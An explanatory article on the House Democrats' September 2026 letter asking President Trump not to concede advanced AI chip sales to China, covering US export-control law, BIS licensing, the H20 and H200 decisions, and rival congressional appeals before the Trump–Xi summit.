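# The House Democrats' letter of September 2026 against AI chip concessions to China

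## How does the United States control the sale of AI chips?

In September 2026 Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, led 15 members of Congress in a letter to President Donald Trump about AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. The signers asked him not to make concessions on sales of advanced AI chips to China at his talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, planned for 24 September in Washington. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful of these chips. Since October 2022 they have needed a government export licence to send them to Chinese buyers, though by the time of the letter the Trump administration had eased the rules for some chips. Federal law leaves most decisions about these licences to the President, so he had the power to do what the signers asked but was not required to.

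### Chips and compute

To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of the model's numbers to improve its outputs. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large blocks of numbers. Most of the calculations in a block do not depend on one another, so AI chips are built to do thousands of them at once, with many small arithmetic units and fast memory close by to supply them with data. Developers connect thousands of these chips because a single chip would take too long to finish a large training run.

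If a training run needs N operations, and each of k chips performs r useful operations a second, the run lasts N/(k × r) seconds. A developer with half the chips must wait twice as long or settle for a smaller run. Buying more of a weaker chip only partly makes up the difference, because the larger cluster uses more electricity and has to pass more data between chips, and r falls while chips wait for that data. Running a finished model also takes chips. Each answer occupies some of them for some time, so the number of chips a company has limits how many customers it can serve and how much work the model can do for each.

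The total calculating capacity available to a company or country for AI is usually called compute. "In the AI race, compute is power," said the analyst Craig Singleton, quoted in the *Secure Line Readout* (2026) of FDD Action, an advocacy group for strict controls. The group says China's chances of catching up depend on three components: the logic chips that do the calculating, the high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. McGuire (2025), testifying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also called advanced chips critical to leadership in AI, but he thought the United States had its most decisive leverage in the machines that make the chips.

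Nvidia's recent chip generations are, in order, Ampere, which includes the A100; Hopper, which includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a weaker chip made for China; Blackwell, which includes the B200, the B300 and a proposed cut-down chip, the B30A; and Rubin. Its American rival AMD sells comparable chips.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The general controls date from October 2022, under President Joe Biden. They were introduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls and grants the licences. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and restricted the equipment with which China might make such chips itself. BIS gave military and human-rights reasons, saying that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including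 nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. In the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, then its head, said he aimed to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and the H800, powerful chips with slower links. BIS closed this gap in October 2023, as its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains. It dropped the test of link speed and, to prevent further workarounds, added a test of "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power for its area. It also extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo,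 including China, to Macau, and to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in any of those places.

### From application to licence

An American company that wants to export AI chips to China must first classify them by finding the matching entry on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of controlled goods. AI chips come under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, and the main test is total processing performance, a measure of computing power. A company that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer. The regulations require a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that extended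 this requirement worldwide, but exports of these chips to China still need a licence.

The company then applies to BIS. According to the National Law Review, a typical application includes the classification, technical specifications, quantity and value of the goods; the names and owners of every party that will handle them; and a statement of who will use them and for what, with supporting contracts and data sheets.

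The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets the timetable for reviewing an application. Within 9 days of registering the application, BIS must check the classification and then approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. BIS controls AI chips for reasons of "regional stability", a category of particular concern to Defense and State. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the law behind them. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

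When the departments disagree about an application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days. The head of a dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days to decide. After that, a dissenting department head has 5 days to appeal to the President. The whole process, from application to settlement or referral to the President, has a limit of 90 days. A case can take much longer, because the limit doesn't count time BIS spends questioning the applicant, checking on the buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government.

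At every stage, the outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a paper by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh the particular goods, buyer and use, though they may still refuse. The standard also affects how many companies apply. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, leaving stronger chips under the presumption. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) predicted about 100 more applications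 a year as a result, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

If BIS plans to refuse a licence, it gives the company its reasons in writing and 20 days to respond. The company can appeal a final denial. A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties named in the application. A false statement in the application voids the licence, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

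Running these controls takes people who understand chips. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, from January 2026, described the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as stretched thin even before the new applications arrived. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said that a year of departures among BIS's career technical experts had "significantly undermined" its ability to run the controls. She was promoting a bill to hire 25 such experts, which had a Republican co-sponsor who had not criticised the chip sales.

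### What the law leaves to the President

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which restored the President's statutory authority over exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The act lists several purposes, which can conflict. The government is to restrict goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security, and to preserve American military superiority. It is also to weigh the cost to the economy before it restricts anything, keep American companies competitive in world markets, and bear in mind that controls by one country alone work less well on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Both opponents and supporters of chip sales can therefore cite the act. Congress required the President to use the authority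 to further all these objectives, but gave no rule for weighing one against another.

Congress also left the executive branch wide discretion over procedure. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section requires the President to control exports. It tells the Secretary of Commerce to keep the list of controlled goods and require licences "as appropriate", in consultation with State, Defense and Energy, and lets the secretary create exceptions. The presumption of denial for AI chips is not in the act; BIS adopted it by regulation and can remove it the same way. Congress did not create the tiers of review committees either. President Clinton (1995), in *Executive Order 12981*, ordered the review procedure on which BIS's regulations rest, and ECRA records only Congress's non-binding "sense" that licensing should be consistent with that order. The act does require a procedure in which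 the appropriate agencies take part and applicants learn why they were denied.

The licensing provisions that follow the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* section require the government to refuse an export that would significantly harm the American defence industry, for instance by reducing the availability of an item the Defense Department is likely to buy. They also bar the government from charging a fee for considering an application. The fee ban has become awkward for the administration, which pairs its approval of H200 sales with a 25% import tariff on the chips. The Congressional Research Service considered it debatable whether the tariff amounts to a forbidden fee, and found no court decision on the question.

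BIS can change the rules quickly because Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary law of rule-making. It need not publish a draft or take comments, and the January 2026 change took effect on the day of publication. A provision printed after the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee of such amendments in advance and explain them, but he does not need their consent. The exemption from rule-making law also removes the usual route for challenging an agency in court, and it is unclear who would have the right to sue over a decision to allow sales. The chip companies might, but the Congressional Research Service points out that a company that won could lose its licences as a result.

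### What a letter from Congress can compel

Much of the pressure on chip exports has come from members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which the House created in 2023 to investigate and recommend policy on China. At a committee hearing in April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, compared selling China advanced AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). The committee can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the House floor. Export-control bills in the House go to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

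In July 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, then the senior Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after the administration lifted its restrictions on the H20 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They cited a newspaper report that Trump had made the decision by the end of an hour-long meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They concluded that he had probably not consulted the four departments, and that they could no longer trust the administration to follow the process Congress had laid down in ECRA. The inference is plausible, but it rests on one account of one meeting. ECRA would also be hard to violate in this way, because it tells the President to rely on his departments "as appropriate". Six months after the letter, BIS made it possible to sell China the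 H200, a stronger chip than the H20.

Executive branch lawyers hold that such letters are not binding. The Justice Department's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017) says that only a house of Congress, or a committee or chairman acting for it, can conduct oversight. Other members, including senior minority members, may ask for information, but agencies need not answer, and the members cannot enforce their requests with a subpoena or contempt charge. The department's *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) took a slightly softer tone, allowing that agencies may give these requests "sympathetic consideration". Under ECRA, however, the government must show licence applications, which are otherwise confidential, to a committee with jurisdiction over export controls if its chairman or senior minority member asks.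 Meeks could therefore demand to see the files on a chip sale, but he could not publish what he found unless the full committee decided to allow it.

Tokuda and her co-signers were asking for a decision about what to offer Xi, which even a subpoena could not have compelled. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* separates members' other ways to apply pressure into those with legal consequences, such as the Senate's power to reject nominees, and those that work only by persuasion. A letter belongs to the second group. To take the decision away from the President, Congress would have to pass a statute and, if he vetoed it, override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each house.

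## What did the letter say, and who signed it?

Tokuda's office announced the letter on 23 September 2026, the first day of Xi's state visit to Washington and the day before his main talks with Trump. Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases, carried the announcement under that date. Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America’s AI advantage* (2026) gave a fuller account on 27 September, three days after the talks, but its headline still described them as upcoming. The letter was a request made before the summit, although readers who first saw the story in Maui Now could easily take it for a response. It was published too late to change much of the preparation.

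Fifteen of the House's 435 members signed the letter, including Tokuda. That was about half as many as had signed a letter on AI diplomacy with China five days earlier. Tokuda's press release described the group as House Democrats. One was Ro Khanna of California, the ranking member (senior Democrat) on the House Select Committee on the CCP, where Tokuda also sits. His position gave the letter more standing than the number of signers suggests. Maui Now mentioned the 13 others but did not name them.

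### The argument

The signers asked Trump to halt any potential concessions on sales of advanced AI chips and to keep strict controls on them under ECRA. As Maui Now reported it, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If the United States gave China its very best AI chips, China would become far more able to dominate the AI race.
2. Keeping those chips for the United States, its allies and its partners is an effective way to slow China's progress in AI.
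3. Next-generation chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell run up to eight times faster than the older processors sold to China.
4. Loopholes and exceptions directly threaten the country's economic stability and its national defence.
5. The administration should therefore maintain strict export controls on advanced AI chips.

The claim about Blackwell's speed is the plainest factual claim here and the only one with a number. Anyone can check it against published specifications, but the result depends on which Blackwell and older chips they compare, and on what task. The words "up to" also mean that eight is the maximum.

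How the best chips would affect China is also a factual question, but answering it takes a forecast rather than a measurement. The signers are right about the direction, since faster chips shorten training runs. But they wrote that such sales would "exponentially increase" China's capacity, which is wrong if taken literally, because the compute a country gains from a shipment is proportional to the number of chips in it. They probably meant "greatly", and how greatly depends on how many chips Trump might allow, for which Maui Now's account gives no figure. "Dominate the AI race" is even vaguer. It could mean having the best model, selling the most AI services or fielding the best AI weapons, and chips may matter more for one of these than for another.

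Even if American chips would greatly help Chinese developers, refusing to sell them might not slow China down much if those developers could make up the difference with Chinese chips, smuggled American ones or computers rented abroad. Whether they can is also a factual question. But when the signers called the policy "effective", they were also judging how much delay would justify the drawbacks of the controls.

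The warning about the economy and defence mixes fact and judgement more thoroughly. The defence claim repeats the military reasons BIS gave for the controls in 2022. The economic claim is harder to support without figures, because a refused sale also costs an American company revenue, and ECRA directs the government to take such losses into account. A reader could accept the defence claim without accepting the economic one.

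The recommendation is a judgement that no measurement of chips could settle. It rests on the unstated premise that slowing China is worth more than anything Trump could get by allowing sales, whether money for American companies or a concession from Xi on another matter. A president going into a negotiation would weigh what he might get in return, but the signers did not discuss this in the passages that Maui Now quoted.

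It is also not entirely clear which chips the signers had in mind. Their reasons concern the "very best" chips, and Blackwell in particular, but their request covers "advanced AI chips", a phrase that would ordinarily include the H200. BIS had already opened the way to H200 sales in January. The eightfold gap is a reason not to sell Blackwell, but if anything it makes selling the weaker chips in the comparison look less dangerous. The request to "maintain" controls also fits keeping the rules as they stood in September better than returning to stricter ones. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still allow H200 sales.

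### Tokuda's record on chips

A year earlier Tokuda had been an original cosponsor of a much stronger measure, the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Ami Bera of California introduced it on 22 August 2025 in response to Trump's announcement that he might allow the sale of cut-down Blackwell chips to China, according to New India Abroad's *Krishnamoorthi, Bera call for congressional review on AI chip exports to China* (2025).

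Under the bill, every export of an advanced AI chip to China would need two approvals. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after a review with the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State. Congress would then have to approve the sale by joint resolution, which passes in the same way as a bill. New India Abroad quoted Krishnamoorthi as saying, "Either Congress says 'yes,' or it doesn't go at all." Either house could therefore stop a sale by not acting, whereas members now need a statute to stop one.

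The sponsors defined the chips by their processing power, performance density and bandwidth, and made narrow exceptions for humanitarian uses, American diplomatic work in China, and goods returned after repair. They set the bill to expire after three years so that Congress would have to reconsider it. Officials would have had to consider the military and human-rights risks of each sale, whether China could get comparable technology elsewhere, and how the decision would affect American companies and workers. The reported passages of the 2026 letter don't mention the last two considerations. If the bill had become law, Trump could not have promised Xi any advanced chips on his own authority, and Tokuda would have had little reason to write the letter.

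Chips are one part of Tokuda's work on China. In April 2026 she questioned witnesses at a hearing on how China pursues American AI despite export controls, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). The next month, shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing to meet Xi, she introduced a resolution reaffirming that Taiwan's future must be settled peacefully. Maui Now's *US Rep. Tokuda joins bipartisan effort to keep Taiwan off the table* reports that both Khanna and the Select Committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan, supported her. Like the September letter, the resolution was meant to name in advance something that Trump should not trade away.

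Other Democrats had been making similar appeals for more than a year. In their July 2025 letter about the H20, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks warned that adversaries would now expect the United States to back down whenever "the right corporate leader" pressured the President, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. In October 2025, before Trump met Xi in South Korea, Senate Democrats led by Chuck Schumer and Catherine Cortez Masto urged him in a letter to protect national security in the trade negotiations, and they headed their announcement with the demand that AI chips never be a "bargaining chip". Before the Beijing meeting of May 2026, Democrats on the Select Committee complained that the administration had neither consulted Congress nor disclosed what Trump was willing to give up, according to the Office of Rep. André Carson's *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities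 Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026).

They had some reason to worry that Trump might use AI chips as a bargaining tool. After that meeting, he described a pending sale of arms to Taiwan, worth up to $14 billion, as a "negotiating chip", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026).

### The other appeals before the summit

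Tokuda's letter came at the end of a busy two weeks in which some members of Congress wanted Trump to keep American technology from China, others wanted him to work with China on the dangers of AI, and several wanted both.

Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took the position closest to Tokuda's. In a floor speech the week before the summit, he said Trump should tell Xi that blocking China's access to the most advanced American AI technology was "non-negotiable", according to *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. On 23 September, the day Tokuda's office published her letter, he held a news conference with Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quoted him as saying that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our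 export controls". Warren objected to the way the administration made its decisions. She wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law, and wanted Nvidia's Jensen Huang "nowhere near the negotiating table". The senators also asked for votes on export-control bills, which Republicans had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Tokuda's letter, as reported, did not ask for such votes.

Other Democrats put cooperation first. Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported that by 14 September House Democrats were circulating a letter by Yassamin Ansari of Arizona that urged Trump to lead an international effort to set rules for AI. On 18 September Meeks, Bera and Sara Jacobs, with 26 other Democrats including Ansari, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They wanted the administration to use the summit to open regular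 talks with China on AI safety, with four aims: common standards and "red lines"; a permanent channel for reporting unusual events and handling emergencies; action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties; and contact between the two countries' researchers. They argued that a model trained in one country can help someone in another make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and that the two countries with the most capable AI had no reliable way to warn each other (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). They also cited warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI the week before that AI without guardrails could endanger humanity.

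Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues have asked Trump to negotiate an agreement with Xi on how the two countries develop, test and use the most advanced AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

Some of these Democrats supported both limits on chip sales to China and diplomacy with it. Bera had introduced the 2025 bill to put chip sales under a congressional vote, and Meeks had protested against the H20 decision; both now led the letter on diplomacy. In the same week, Khanna signed Tokuda's letter and scheduled a virtual hearing for 23 September on an AI safety agreement with China, with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, among the witnesses. IANS reported that Khanna wanted "basic inspections and safety standards" and had written to the Chinese developers Moonshot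 AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, asking them to commit to a binding agreement with American AI laboratories.

Schumer argued in his floor speech that the United States could stay ahead in AI and limit its risks at the same time, but he was speaking of safeguards at home. Denying China chips while asking for its help with safety is consistent as long as Xi wants safety talks for their own sake. Both governments have reason to fear an AI-designed pathogen, whoever has more chips. But if Xi made access to chips a condition of an agreement, Khanna and those who think like him would have to choose between the agreement and the chip restrictions, and Tokuda's letter suggests keeping the restrictions.

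On the Republican side, Moolenaar also warned Trump against concessions in a letter of 18 September. The Straits Times reported that he called for "redoubled" efforts to keep China away from American AI technology and from the chipmaking technology of the United States and its allies. Tokuda and her co-signers asked Trump to maintain strict limits, whereas Moolenaar wanted tighter ones that also covered the means of making chips. Unlike Tokuda's letter, which had a single subject, his also asked Trump to confront Xi over reports that Chinese entities had helped Iran to target American troops, to reject Chinese objections to arms sales to Taiwan "out of hand", and to keep up pressure over detained Americans.

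The parties held similar positions on technology controls. Moolenaar, Schumer and Tokuda all opposed concessions to Xi, and the bills Schumer promoted had Republican sponsors. But the parties disagreed about whom to blame, and at the news conference Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race".

Members of both parties also agreed on safety. On 24 September, as the leaders met, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, released a letter from its co-chairs, Democrat Tom Suozzi and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick, and its AI working group. They asked Trump to coordinate with China on testing AI systems and reporting incidents, and to set clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity aimed at critical American infrastructure.

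### The White House's reply

The White House does not appear to have answered Tokuda's letter publicly. The closest it came was a statement responding to Schumer, which a spokesman, Kush Desai, emailed the day the letter was released. According to Roll Call, Desai wrote that "these same Democrats" had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas, and that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

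Desai had a point about the Biden years, when Nvidia could for a time lawfully sell China the A800 and H800. But Biden's officials later barred those sales, and Schumer had made a different charge, that Trump bargained away the controls in talks with Beijing. The boast about rigour is hard to reconcile with the administration's decisions to allow sales of the H20 and then the H200, though it has also tried to stop Nvidia's stronger B200 from reaching China through other countries. Desai also did not promise that Trump would keep chips out of his talks with Xi, which Tokuda and her co-signers had requested.

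## What had the Trump administration already allowed China to buy?

Tokuda and her co-signers had good reason to expect a concession. In 2025 the Trump administration twice agreed to let Nvidia sell China an AI chip that it had blocked until then, first the H20 in July and then the much stronger H200 in December. Both times it wanted a share of the revenue, and the decision was connected to Trump's dealings with Xi. Trump had also talked about selling China a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

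### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limits that BIS set in October 2023, so for more than a year it could ship the chip to China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed one, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, so it did not have to amend its published rules. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use.

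The ban lasted about three months. Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-July Huang, who was in Beijing for a trade fair, announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, good enough to keep Chinese developers using American technology. He also said its release was part of a trade deal under which China would resume shipping rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. The link to magnets matters more for the letter because the administration had relaxed a control it imposed for a military reason in return for something unrelated, which is the kind of trade the signers wanted Trump to rule out.

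In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in exchange for the licences. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete and said he might allow a Blackwell chip with its power reduced by 30 to 50%. His remark about Blackwell led to the bill Tokuda cosponsored that month.

### Busan and Blackwell

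Before meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Trump told reporters that he expected to discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Afterwards he said that they had talked about chips but not about Blackwell, and that China would discuss its purchases with Nvidia while the US government acted as a sort of referee. A few days later he said in a television interview that the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself. He had made no concession on Blackwell, but the phrase "most advanced" did not rule out selling China a cut-down version.

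The deal the two leaders reached made export controls part of the trade relationship. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In return, the United States suspended for one year a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the core of the bargain as each side's pledge to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation, above all American controls on semiconductors and Chinese controls on rare earths.

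If Triolo is right, Xi could call any new American chip control a breach of the truce, and could ask for looser controls in return for renewing it. The truce ran until November 2026, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, so an extension was bound to be an issue at the September summit.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if 25% went to the US government. According to JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's MI325X, a chip of the same class. It did not cover Blackwell or Rubin. Trump said the policy would protect national security, create American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI. He said he had told Xi about it and Xi had "responded positively", but he did not name anything China had given in return.

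The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Fortune (2025) saw the approval as a sign of his growing power and closeness to the President. This explains why Warren wanted him kept out of the negotiations, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the regulation itself, BIS wrote that the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not explain how sales to China would secure them.

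### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set two ceilings that a chip must fall under to qualify for case-by-case review. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The second ceiling is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which is how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP ceiling just above AMD's chip rather than Nvidia's.

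A chip below the ceilings gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also certifies that it meets many other conditions, several of which concern quantity. For each product, the exporter may send China and Macau no more than half the total processing power it has shipped to customers in the United States. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so an older chip that sold well in the United States has a large quota for China. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have a quota of zero.

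The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity needed to make chips of similar or better quality for American users. That is hard for Nvidia to promise. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company could not meet demand and expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Nvidia might still be able to make the promise honestly if the H200s came from stock, or if "normal lead times", which the rule allows for, have grown very long. But an official who wanted to refuse a licence could easily cite the shortage as a reason.

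Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications, which it may do by testing a sample. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. This testing should catch an exporter who sends a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but it does not show how the buyer will use the chips.

BIS relies on assurances about the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no blacklisted party will get access to them over the internet. It must describe how the buyer screens customers and physically secures the chips. It must also list any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any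 model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

These checks go further than anything BIS had publicly asked of H20 buyers. But most of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, who gives it to the exporter, who then passes it to BIS. The bureau promised to "routinely" confirm the accuracy of relevant parts, using whatever methods it saw fit, while it was losing the technical experts who would have to do this work.

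### Can the government take a share?

The revenue share has been legally doubtful from the start. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has enforced the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the services the shipper used. A percentage of chip revenue has the same flaw. Critics also cite the ban on licence fees in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

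The administration never published a legal basis for the 15% arrangement of August 2025. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said at the time that the Commerce Department was still working out its legality. At the end of that month Nvidia said that no regulation had yet codified the payment, according to Fortune (2025). A payment that a company must make to get its licence looks very much like a fee, though defenders could call it voluntary. Defenders had a better argument on the constitutional point. The manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a chip that goes straight from there to China has arguably never been "exported from any State", though this argument would not help with ECRA.

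For the H200, the administration instead charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States. Trump imposed it in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to chips within the same performance thresholds as the new export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

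The export rule effectively requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States, where they can be taxed. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review; shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as Covington points out. The laboratory test must also take place in the United States. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore be shipped across the Pacific, taxed and tested, then shipped back across to China. People familiar with the arrangement described the detour mainly as a way around the ban on export fees, according to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*.

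Formally, this answers the constitutional objection, because a tariff on imports is not a tax on exports. But Trump exempted chips that companies import for American data centres, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with section 232's national security rationale, because importers pay nothing on the chips that stay in the country but a quarter of the value of those that pass through. Routing chips through the United States also loses the administration its better argument about the H20, since a chip that has landed there is plainly exported from a State when it goes on to China.

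No court appears to have ruled on either version. The Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's wider tariffs early in 2026, but he had imposed those under an emergency-powers law, not section 232. The companies that pay the chip tariff have the clearest grounds to sue, but doing so would put their licences at risk.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

By the time Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Daily Sabah reported that each could buy up to 75,000 chips, from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Together the licences allowed up to about 750,000 chips, but none had been delivered. Huang was not on the original list for the trip, but Trump invited him, which raised hopes that the two would get the sales started.

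Trump and Xi did not settle the issue of chip exports at their summit, and officials gave different accounts of whether they had discussed it. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" and that it was for China to decide on H200 purchases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* reports that Trump acknowledged the H200 had come up. Asked about this, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said only that China had stated its position on American chip restrictions many times.

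Greer and Trump may both have been right. Greer was talking about American controls, and by then the obstacle to H200 sales came from China. On the flight home, Trump blamed Beijing, which he thought had rejected the H200 to build up its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, more than 400 aircraft engines and over $10 billion of farm products, and Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*. But the leaders do not seem to have reaffirmed the Busan pledge on export controls. When asked about extending the truce, Greer said only that there was "a willingness on both sides", and Triolo warned in DigiChina that a delay until September would probably mean there were serious disagreements over the terms.

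The meeting with Xi slipped to September. Xi might want something on technology, and Trump had little more to offer on the H200, which he had already approved. Any better chip would have to be some form of Blackwell. This helps explain why the signers emphasized the "very best" chips, though that emphasis left their position on the H200 unclear.

### How little China bought

Chinese companies bought very few of the chips that Trump had allowed them to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. It sold about $50 million worth in the following quarter, and Kress explained on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders had not arrived. The government's 15% share of those sales would have been $7.5 million.

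The H200 eventually did better. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites a January 2026 Reuters report that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips, starting with three internet companies. Four months after that report, nobody had received any, but deliveries had begun by the summer. Kress said on the August call that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. That revenue was $89 billion, so the shipments brought in less than $890 million. Kress's figure was the latest official one when Tokuda's office released the letter.

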